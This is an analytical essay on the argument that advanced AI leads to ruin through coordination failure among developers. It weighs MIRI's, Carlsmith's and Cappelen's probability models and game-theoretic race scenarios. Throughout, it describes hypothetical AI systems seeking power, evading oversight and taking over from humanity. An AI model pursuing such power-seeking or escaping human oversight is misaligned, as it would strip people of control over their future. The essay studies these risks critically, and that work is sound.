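# Is Ruin the Default Outcome of Advanced AI? The Argument from Coordination Failure

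## The argument and its sources

The default-ruin view holds that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will bring humanity to ruin unless something unusual prevents it. Its supporters reason roughly as follows. Several companies, and perhaps some states, are trying to build machines that think better than people do. Nobody yet knows how to make such machines safe. A company that stopped to find out would fall behind those that carried on, and no authority can make them all stop together. So somebody builds such a machine before anybody knows how to control it, and humans lose control of their future or die.

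Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at almost all mental work. The program Stockfish already has such a lead in chess, but a superintelligence would also have it in fields such as physics, business and war. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its makers, or humanity, intend. If a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings and it learns to flatter them, that is a small alignment failure. A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its day, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Ruin means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. In the second case, people might live on much as gorillas do now, in whatever places a stronger species leaves them. A coordination failure is an outcome worse for everyone than one they could have reached by acting together, as when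 fishing crews empty a bay that would have fed them all indefinitely if each had taken less.

### The four premises

1. Developers can build AI able to end human control over the future, and will be able to do so soon.
2. Making that AI safe costs time or effort, enough to put a developer that pays the cost behind its rivals.
3. Developers and states will not achieve enough joint restraint (holding back together, by agreement, law or enforcement), because humanity does not act as one agent.
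4. AI that developers build without that restraint ends in ruin.

If all four premises hold, ruin is the default outcome, meaning what happens if nobody changes course. Premises 1 and 4 concern machines, and premise 3 concerns people. Premise 2 connects them because it makes the competition a race in which a developer that takes more care falls behind. If safety took no extra time or resources, a careful developer could go as fast as a careless one, and the rivalry would do little harm.

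What counts as "enough" in premise 3 depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment needs six extra months of work, a short truce among a handful of companies might be enough. If it needs fifty years, the restraint has to last that long and bind everyone who acquires the means to build advanced AI in the meantime. So the harder the technical problem is, the less pessimistic about society one has to be to accept premise 3.

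Premises 3 and 4 are also in tension. If superintelligence kills whoever builds it, there is no benefit in winning the race, and a government that understood this would not want to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a similar argument about the United States. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. On those same assumptions, they argue, a race raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, and undermines liberal democracy. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why coordination should be difficult when four of the people caught up in the race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. Premise 3 therefore depends on some capable developers doubting premise 4, or believing that the danger lies in other people's AI rather than their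 own. Such doubts are easy to come by, and a few developers who have them may be enough for premise 3 to hold.

A reader who gives each of the four premises a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets about 41 per cent for the probability that all four are true. Some supporters reject this way of counting. *P(doom|AGI) is high* (2023), a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that there are several ways to fail (bad goals, goals that do not take hold in the system, misuse, poor coordination among many actors) and that any one of them is enough for disaster. A commenter replied that the post would have to show, for each failure, that it leads to disaster even if everything else goes well, and that it had not done so for any of them. The commenter is right about the burden of proof, but the two ways of counting are compatible. The argument needs all four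 premises to be true, and the ways to fail are different ways that premise 4 could be true, so a long list of them raises confidence only in premise 4.

### From evolution to AI

In the earliest of the main texts, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked whether competition, left to itself, would go on producing things worth having. He imagined people who have copied their minds into computers. These "uploads" can hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, then their decisions about their own lives. Those who insist on doing their own thinking lose out over time to the rest. The process might end in a rich and very clever economy with nobody conscious in it. In a second scenario the minds stay conscious, but competition leaves them nothing except drudgery. Neither scenario involves AI with a badly conceived goal system,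 which Bostrom listed separately among the disasters that would end the world suddenly.

The only escape Bostrom could find was what he called a singleton, a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the top. A country that taxed ruthless efficiency and subsidised humane ways of living would fall behind countries that did neither, so selection would resume between countries. Premise 3 derives from this argument, though Bostrom claimed less for it than his successors do. He wrote that he was not predicting these outcomes, and he saw no strong reason either for or against thinking that evolution tends towards them by default. He also noted that political integration has grown over the long run, and warned that a singleton might turn into a permanent global tyranny.

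In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) popularized the idea that when competition is intense enough, those who sacrifice some other value for an advantage displace those who will not. He hoped for a "Gardener", a superintelligence powerful enough to end the competition and devoted to human values. Bostrom had also included a benevolent superintelligent machine among the possible singletons. At this stage of the argument, superintelligence was a possible solution to coordination failure as well as a danger.

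Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came to believe that cure was out of reach. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's, will kill everyone. He would have settled for a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He argued that the central difficulty is that humanity gets only one "critical try". Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive a failure at a dangerous level of ability to learn from it.

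Yudkowsky also explained why developers cannot just decide not to build advanced AI. Suitable chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If all the powerful developers refrained together, they would only gain time, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. Building a weak, safe system would not help either, because someone else would build a strong one a few months later. A careful developer would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop all the others, and an AI capable of that would lose the safety that comes from being weak.

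This argument supports premise 3 differently from the usual picture of a race. Restraint fails even if the leaders are willing to hold back, because the number of actors who must do so keeps growing. How much time restraint would gain depends on how fast that number grows, and Yudkowsky gives no derivation for the two years or the five developers.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put the case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lawfare quotes its central claim that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The technical reasoning starts from the observation that engineers grow these systems through training rather than designing their inner workings. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) says that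 by default humanity would lose control of the AI. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, reports wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but much less agreement that it would kill everybody.

*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, considers whether states could avoid racing by building superintelligence together. It cites two disasters, the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and concludes that people put up with about three delays. Managers had already postponed the Challenger launch three times before the fatal one. The page argues that an international project whose safety test had failed three times would probably go ahead the fourth time, because another delay would be embarrassing.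 Two accidents are thin evidence for a rule about human institutions. Still, the page makes clear that Yudkowsky and Soares want states to agree not to build superintelligence, at least for now, and that they think an agreement to build it jointly would also lead to ruin.

### MIRI's statement of the case

MIRI's *The Problem* summarizes the whole view. It starts with premise 1, arguing that AI will not stall at human level because developers can give a system ten times the computing power, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

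Most of the rest defends premise 4. MIRI argues that a superintelligence will pursue its goals doggedly because long and difficult tasks require this. Stockfish, for example, changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes but always plays to win. MIRI also argues that the goals will probably be wrong, because training rewards behaviour and can leave behind any inner drive that happens to produce it, much as evolution selected for offspring and left humans with a taste for sugar and fat. Wrong goals at that level of ability are lethal, on this argument, because nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources and no rivals. Humans use up resources, and they might build a rival AI.

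One objection is that people could remain useful trading partners, since Ricardo's law of comparative advantage implies that even a party who is better at everything gains from trade with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the law doesn't protect the weaker party once the stronger one gains more by taking than by trading, and cites what happened to horses after the arrival of the motor car.

The document overstates one step when it claims that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. Chess programs entered human tournaments in the 1960s, but none beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. The length of such an interval matters for the whole argument, because several years with AI of roughly human ability would give researchers something to study and governments a reason to negotiate, and premise 3 would have to hold under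 those conditions.

Premises 2 and 3 get much less space. For premise 2, MIRI points to OpenAI, which announced a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead the team, said that the company was cutting corners on safety and giving the work too few resources. The episode shows safety losing out inside a leading company, but not that pressure from rivals was the reason, as premise 2 requires. For premise 3, which concerns joint restraint, MIRI observes that a cautious project can halt without stopping an incautious one, and that even clear evidence of danger may not produce the political will for an international halt, particularly once economies depend on AI.

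MIRI proposes a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until researchers know how to align it, which could take generations. As a first step, it asks governments to build an "off switch" by identifying the developers, tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. MIRI argues that action by the United States and a few allies would not be enough.

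MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. They are assuming that restraint fails. A reader who accepts their figure but thinks forceful government action is as likely as not would put the overall chance at about 45 per cent, plus some allowance for the danger that would remain if governments did act. Some of the experts MIRI cites in support are also much less certain. Leike gave a range of 10 to 90 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has given estimates of both 10 per cent within twenty years and more than 50 per cent.

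### A claim about AI and a claim about species

Two claims recur in this literature. The narrow one is that developing AI the way companies do now will end in ruin unless something unusual prevents it. The general one is that any technological species unable to act as a single agent will eventually bring disaster on itself through competition, with or without AI.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI accepts the narrow claim but rejects the general one. In *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, Bensinger (2023) says that he is not pessimistic about society across the board and does not think most technology is dangerous. He thinks his argument needs only weak assumptions about people. One is that if fifty large AI companies could all use dangerous AGI, at least one would. This is likely if the companies decide independently. If each has a 5 per cent chance of going ahead,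 the chance that at least one does is about 92 per cent. But a law that bound all fifty would break that independence, so the example cannot show that joint restraint will fail. To argue that it will, Bensinger relies on a second assumption, that humanity is not a "super-agent" that reliably scales up its efforts to match the size of a problem.

One can also accept the general claim and reject the narrow one. Someone might think alignment is easy and still expect obedient AI systems, working for rival owners, to bring about Bostrom's empty economy. Or they might expect engineered diseases to wipe out humanity first. A treaty that permanently prevented superintelligence would rule out the narrow claim without affecting the general one.

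Opinion on the narrow claim falls into three main camps. Some expect ruin, as Yudkowsky did in 2022 when he wrote that the present situation "is not what a surviving world looks like". Others expect it only if nobody changes course. *P(doom|AGI) is high* puts the chance of doom at about 90 per cent once AGI exists, but its author is fairly optimistic that people can simply stop building it. A third camp expects society to adapt as the danger becomes plain. The researcher Stefan Schubert, who pressed Bensinger to answer this view, worded it as "people will rise to the occasion".

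Schubert also argued to Bensinger that nobody should be very confident of ruin, because whether AI brings ruin depends on how society responds, and nobody knows how it will respond. Bensinger agreed that this uncertainty is one of his largest reasons for hope. But he thought that if a problem demands enough of civilisation, someone can be confident that civilisation will fall short even with no idea how events will unfold. In his view, a public panic that delayed superintelligence from 2035 to 2055 would still end in catastrophe, because the alignment problem would still be unsolved. His answer depends on that belief about alignment, so someone who thinks twenty years of work would solve the problem has good reason to side with Schubert.

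## What "default outcome" means

The claim that ruin is the default outcome of advanced AI can mean any of four things. It may be a forecast that, all things considered, ruin will probably happen. It may be a conditional claim that ruin will follow if nobody changes course, which is how the four premises use the phrase. It may describe a tendency towards ruin that people have to keep resisting. Or it may place the burden of proof on anyone who expects humanity to survive, so that ruin is assumed until they give an argument for survival.

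### Forecasts and conditional claims

Suppose ruin is 50 per cent likely if developers and governments carry on as they are, and 15 per cent likely if they change course. Someone who thinks a change of course is as likely as not will forecast a 32.5 per cent chance of ruin, the average of the two figures. Someone who accepts both figures but thinks a change 90 per cent likely will forecast 18.5 per cent, and someone who thinks it 10 per cent likely will forecast 46.5 per cent. All three agree about how dangerous AI is in each case and disagree only about how likely developers and governments are to change course.

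Paul Christiano, who co-invented the technique of training chatbots on human ratings and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has published both a forecast and a conditional estimate. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), published in September 2026, he put the "all-things-considered" risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. Two months later, in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he said the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. By a takeover he means that AI systems decide what happens on Earth as humans do now, which counts as ruin even if everybody lives. He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he does not expect developers to go as fast as they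 can. He gave no period for the coin flip, so readers cannot combine it with the 15 per cent to work out how likely he thinks developers are to change course.

His forecast has also changed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes him as saying that the risk over the next year looks more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and that it would be well above 10 per cent if developers went full speed ahead. He said two developments in the preceding two months had greatly changed his view of how quickly AI could advance.

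MIRI's figure of over 90 per cent is also conditional, but its condition is broader than Christiano's. His figure of 50 per cent is for a world in which developers take every shortcut. MIRI's is for any world without an aggressive policy response, including those in which companies take moderate care and governments pass modest laws. MIRI's figure also covers only extinction, whereas Christiano's includes takeovers that people survive. MIRI and Christiano therefore disagree by more than the gap between 50 and 90 suggests.

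In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) also gave an unconditional forecast of over 90 per cent for ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes.

Premise 3, that developers and states will not achieve enough joint restraint, could mean that they will not hold back as things stand, in which case the four premises lead to a conditional claim. It could also mean that they will not hold back no matter what anyone tries. The premises then lead to a forecast, and the argument needs much stronger evidence about how people will behave.

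### Tendencies and presumptions

If every farmer stopped work, most of humanity would starve. Mass starvation is the default in the sense that people must keep working to prevent it. But nobody forecasts it, and it does not follow from carrying on as we are, because that includes farming. To estimate how likely such an outcome is, one has to know how dependable the efforts to prevent it are.

*The lethal reality hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a very general argument of this kind. A complex system has far more states in which it fails than states in which it works, just as most arrangements of a watch's parts do not tell the time. So civilisation will survive only if some specific and powerful mechanism keeps it within the narrow range of states it can survive in. One reply was that mosquitoes are complex systems too, and by this logic they should be very easy to wipe out.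 Living populations reproduce and adapt, and people can also plan and coordinate. The rejoinder was that threats to a whole species seldom give the quick feedback needed to adapt or correct course. The mosquito example shows that counting the states in which a system fails does not tell us how likely it is to fail. But the rejoinder has some force in the case of AI, if Yudkowsky is right that humanity gets only one critical try.

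In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend something close to a presumption of ruin. They put the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, asking them to explain how humanity will survive rather than merely criticise accounts of how it might not. In a published commentary, the philosopher Leonard Dung takes a more even-handed position, that neither side may assume its view is true just because no one has refuted it.

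Dung is right about probabilities, because shifting the burden of proof doesn't change the evidence. A presumption makes more sense as a rule for decisions, such as requiring developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it. Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics points out a difficulty even with this use in a second commentary. Under the precautionary principle, very roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. A single decision to build a slightly more capable system adds little risk and promises large benefits, so a regulator applying the principle would probably allow it. A regulator who considered all such decisions together might find the total risk unacceptable. The principle doesn't specify whether regulators should assess these decisions separately or together. Vredenburgh expects politicians to assess them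 separately, given how they have handled climate change.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to calculate a forecast is Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Joseph Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises about the world by 2070, assuming each time that the earlier ones are true:

1. Developers can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
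2. Developers have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
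6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Multiplying the six probabilities gave him about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to over 10 per cent. Small changes in the six probabilities can produce a revision of that size. Six premises at 61 per cent each multiply to about 5 per cent, and six at 68 per cent multiply to about 10 per cent.

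In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares suspected that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent came from his method of multiplying probabilities. If someone splits an argument into *n* steps and tries to look reasonably unsure about each, the product tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith had offered both a six-step and a three-step version, and his estimate lies between these two figures.

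MIRI's researchers call this the multiple stage fallacy. It involves leaving out routes to the outcome that skip a step and not raising the probabilities of later steps enough. If the first few steps come true, whatever made them true has probably made the rest more likely too. Soares's example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and arrived at a very small chance. A candidate who gets through the early stages has shown that he campaigns well, so his chances in the later stages should rise.

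Soares also tried the method on himself. With Carlsmith's three-step version he gave 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. With the six-step version his quick guesses came to 69 per cent. His opinion had not changed, so he took the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy either.

In his replies to the comments, Carlsmith argued that some outcomes do require many separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and, soon after, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought an argument should be divided where the real uncertainties lie. If a hidden factor links the steps, such as Trump's skill as a campaigner, it should become a premise itself. In his view, the case for AI catastrophe needs at least the claims that the AI arrives by 2070, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it. Someone can doubt these for largely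 unrelated reasons. For example, the difficulty of alignment has no obvious connection with when AI arrives. He accepted that his premises miss some routes to catastrophe, such as people blundering even though alignment is easy, but he did not think these made up most of the risk.

Carlsmith has the stronger argument about the three-step version, since three steps are too few to count as padding. Soares used the same three steps and got 77 per cent where Carlsmith got about 5 per cent, so nearly all of the gap comes from the probabilities they assigned to each step rather than from the structure.

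### What has to go right

Soares's more ambitious point was that survival requires many things to go right. To illustrate this with made-up numbers, he supposed that humanity needs three things: at least twenty years to prepare (50 per cent likely), an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy (75 per cent), and a research community that works on it seriously and competently (60 per cent). The chance of getting all three is 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether humanity needs all three, since it might survive with only two. If humanity has a 30 per cent chance of surviving when at least one is missing, its overall chance rises to about 46 per cent.

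In the 2022 post, Soares gave a much longer list of conditions for avoiding ruin, under three headings. The first is the state of the world: a leading organisation must know of a workable pivotal act and have enough time to carry it out, either because it is several years ahead or because all its rivals are cautious too. The second is technical success: researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, mostly without an AGI to study. The third is how well the organisation works: its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology or leave to start rival projects. Ruin is then "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many failures is enough to cause it.

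Soares recognised the objection that he was now committing the same fallacy in reverse. Multiplying the probabilities of many successes makes survival look unlikely, just as multiplying the probabilities of six premises makes ruin look unlikely. He conceded that the items are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. A longer list therefore cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that humanity proves much more competent about AGI than it has been about everything else. He thought that chance was small, and cited the American response to COVID-19, in which the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought.

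With that concession, the argument depends on a judgment about competence rather than on the length of the list. One botched response to a pandemic is weak support for a forecast of over 90 per cent. Soares also takes it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity but, as a commenter pointed out, does not list this as a premise. Bensinger replied that humans are poor at science and engineering, because evolution never selected for these skills, and that AI would easily surpass human ability. This is an argument for the missing premise, but a sceptic could reasonably consider the premise far from certain.

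### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk from the side of survival. They describe four ways in which humanity could live through the next few thousand years:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, and nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
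- **Oversight:** some of that AI does have destructive goals, but people reliably detect it and shut it down.

They compare these to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each covering the holes in the others, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. Their definition of destruction is narrower than ruin, because it includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, but not a future in which AI governs and leaves people much personal freedom.

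They raise a problem for each story. Investment and recent progress are evidence against a technical plateau. A ban would need worldwide agreement among rivals who each stand to gain from continuing development. They also doubt that alignment would be stable. AI systems that had no interest in humans and left for space would do no harm, but the companies would then build others that they could use. Oversight would have to be almost perfect, because small risks add up over long periods. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, for example, comes to about 63 per cent over a thousand years.

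They calculate a total by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They did this for several imaginary people. The table gives the chance each person assigns to a story succeeding if the ones to its left have failed.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
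| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Four barriers that each fail half the time give a risk of about 6 per cent, and four that each fail nine times in ten give about 66 per cent. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The three philosophers do not endorse any row and conclude only that the risk is at least 5 per cent, because the strong optimist's confidence seems unreasonable to them. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity still needs to be 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight will work to keep the risk down to 5 per cent.

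Each probability takes the earlier failures into account, so the method does not assume that the barriers are independent. But a person who writes 50 per cent in every column is treating them as independent, and that can be a serious mistake. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent, in which case each barrier fails 20 per cent of the time, or incompetent, in which case each fails 80 per cent of the time. Each barrier then has a 50 per cent chance of failing overall, but all four fail together about 21 per cent of the time, more than three times the 6.25 per cent in the table. This is because each failure is evidence that humanity is incompetent, which raises the chance that the next barrier fails from 50 per cent to 68, 76 and then 79. The same reasoning would help Soares's opponents if survival required four successes, because the chance of survival would also be about 21 per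 cent instead of 6.

Barriers can also undermine one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster to alarm them, governments do not impose a ban, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

Dung thinks the method tends to overstate the danger, because it leaves out ways of surviving that nobody has thought of and so counts them as destruction. His example is a world with many misaligned superhuman systems beyond human control, where none can take over because the others would stop it. Carlsmith's method tends to understate the danger, because it leaves out any route to disaster he did not consider. Dung therefore suggests using both, with the survival calculation as an upper bound on the risk and calculations like Carlsmith's as a lower bound.

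Vredenburgh's commentary casts doubt on the upper bound, which holds only if a single success keeps humanity safe. She points to dangers that build up as many institutions come to depend on connected AI systems, much as banks gradually become fragile before a financial crisis. These dangers would still build up if AI stopped improving, so the true figure could be higher than the survival stories imply.

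### Uncertainty and human response

The researcher Lauro Langosco has answered people who reject high estimates of ruin simply because the future is hard to predict. He distinguishes tasks that succeed by default from tasks that fail by default. Engineers have built so many bridges that even an outsider who knows nothing about a new one's design can expect that it will probably stand. But first attempts, such as the test launch of a new rocket, usually fail, and so do defences against a competent adversary, as in computer security. Uncertainty about a new rocket is therefore no reason to expect a successful flight. Langosco thinks that aligning an AGI would be both a first attempt and a contest with an adversary, so an optimist needs a concrete reason for hope, such as a plausible way for the world to hold off building AGI for forty years while researchers solve alignment.

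A critic objected that the two sides are disputing whether AGI is more like a rocket or a bridge. Langosco agreed that his contrast should not persuade a sceptic without a separate argument that alignment fails by default. But the contrast does show why "nobody can predict the future" is a poor reply to someone who has already given such an argument.

The record of earlier predictions can also cast doubt on a forecast of ruin. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) argues that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. Schubert cited Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, along with forecasts of exhausted resources and of mass computer failure in the year 2000. He thought most or all of these disasters could have happened if people had not acted with determination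 and ingenuity.

One reply is that the press predicts disasters all the time, and many were never coming. If a danger was never real, its failure to arrive is not evidence of how well people respond. Soares replies that the pandemic was a warning and governments responded badly to it. Schubert offered sleepwalk bias as one reason to think forecasts are too gloomy, which stronger opposing reasons might outweigh. He did not claim that people always avert a disaster they can see coming. His argument is probably weaker for AI if the most dangerous stage passes quickly, since people had years or decades to react in several of his examples.

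Sleepwalk bias is an error in moving from a conditional claim to a forecast. The objection does not apply to MIRI's figure of over 90 per cent, which is explicitly conditional on governments not having acted. It does apply to Soares's unconditional figure, and his answer to it depends heavily on his low opinion of human competence.

A forecast can also change what it describes. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional predictions for this reason. Suppose, using the earlier figures, that the risk of ruin is 50 per cent if governments do not change course and 15 per cent if they do, and that they change course only if a trusted forecast of ruin exceeds 30 per cent. Any forecast above 30 per cent is too high, because governments respond and the risk falls to 15. Any other forecast is too low, because they do nothing and the risk stays at 50. No single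 published figure can be right, but the two conditional figures stay correct whatever anyone publishes.

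## Kinds of coordination failure, and how groups behave in them

Premise 3 concerns joint restraint among developers and states. How hard this restraint is to achieve depends partly on what each of them would gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes several situations that can end in coordination failure and that call for different remedies.

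In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all are better off if nobody defects than if everyone does. Two shopkeepers who open on Sundays to win each other's customers can end up with the same sales as before and no day off. A promise to close doesn't help, since each gains by breaking it even if the other keeps it. They need some form of enforcement that makes opening on a Sunday cost more than it brings in. If they expect to compete for years, fear of retaliation can sometimes keep them both closed. But Dasdan's working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the standard result on cooperation in repeated games assumes patient players, endless rounds and moves that everyone can see. A race that ends when somebody wins has no later round in which to retaliate.

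In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, but one who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare goes hungry. Each prefers to hunt the stag only if the other does too, so each needs assurance that the other will do his part. Promises and inspections can be enough to secure cooperation, because a hunter who trusts his partner gains nothing by deserting him.

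In a weakest-link game, the least careful party sets the result for everyone, as when one farmer's neglected stretch of dyke floods the whole valley. Success requires everyone to comply, which is hard to achieve in a large group. If each of ten parties independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is about 60 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, each party would have to be about 99 per cent reliable.

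A threshold public good is a benefit that a group gets only if its total contributions reach a certain level, such as the number of sandbags needed to hold back a river. Unlike in a weakest-link game, some villagers can fill extra bags to make up for others who fill none. If everyone knows how many bags are needed, a villager whose bags would complete the wall has a strong reason to fill them. That reason is weaker if nobody knows the number, because any one bag will probably make no difference.

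### A race between two developers

The same two companies can face different games depending on how dangerous their work is. Suppose each is building a powerful AI and can either take care or race. Winning is worth 1, losing without a disaster is worth 0.6, and a disaster that ruins both companies is worth 0. If no disaster happens, a company that races alone wins, and two companies that make the same choice are equally likely to win. The probability of disaster is 0 if both take care, *d* if only one races, and *D* if both race.

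Two careful developers can each expect 0.8, the average of 1 and 0.6. A lone racer can expect 1 − *d*, and its careful rival 0.6 × (1 − *d*). Two racers can each expect 0.8 × (1 − *D*).

| *d* | *D* | Both careful | Lone racer | Its careful rival | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.64 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.48 | Stag hunt |
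| 30% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.40 | Caution always pays |

At risks of 10 and 20 per cent, a developer does better by racing than by being careful, whether its rival is careful (0.90 rather than 0.80) or racing (0.64 rather than 0.54). Both developers therefore race and get 0.64 each, although they would each get 0.80 if both were careful. A penalty for racing of more than 0.1, a tenth of the value of winning, would make caution the better choice in both cases.

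If the risk of ruin is 30 per cent when one developer races and 40 per cent when both do, each prefers caution if its rival is cautious and racing if its rival races. A developer should then be cautious if it thinks its rival is more than 37.5 per cent likely to be cautious. If the risks are 30 and 50 per cent, a developer does better to be cautious even if its rival races, so caution requires neither enforcement nor trust. In a fourth case, with risks of 10 and 40 per cent, each developer wants to race only if the other does not, a game known as chicken.

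The value of winning is the same in every row, and only the danger changes. Developers' beliefs about the danger determine which game they play. Suppose one developer believes the figures in the first row and the other believes those in the second. The optimist races whatever its rival does. The pessimist expects this and races too, because racing is then worth 0.48 to it and caution only 0.42, although it values mutual caution at 0.80. Convincing one of two rivals that AI is dangerous may therefore leave both racing.

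Beliefs about the rival also matter. A government that thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as ruin would value losing at 0 instead of 0.6. If the risk of ruin is 30 per cent when one side races and 40 per cent when both do, mutual caution is then worth 0.5, racing alone 0.7, racing together 0.3 and being left behind 0. The game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

Writers disagree about which game describes AI. Dasdan argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and that coordination over AI is harder than it was over nuclear weapons. His argument requires that each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, which isn't true in the second and third rows of the table. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) rejects the prisoner's dilemma description in its title. In it, a philosophy teacher describes students who ask why anyone is still building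 such dangerous machines, and the usual answer, that AGI is an arms race.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) first set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race makes war, misuse and loss of control more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first state to build AGI might not dominate the others, who could steal its model or sabotage its data centres. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

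That is correct only in the strict sense. With their final figures, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races, so on these figures alone it still has a reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race, but they argue that no state can be certain of this and that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. They could have gone further, because they count the extra danger only when both states race. If a lone racer also risks disaster, racing alone is worth less than 3 and the game becomes a stag hunt.

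### The unilateralist's curse

Coordination can fail even if nobody is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take an irreversible step alone. Each member judges independently whether the step is a good idea. If the step is harmful and each of ten members has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

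The most optimistic member's judgment decides what happens, even if the members' average judgment is excellent and they have no bias towards action. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits, believing they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

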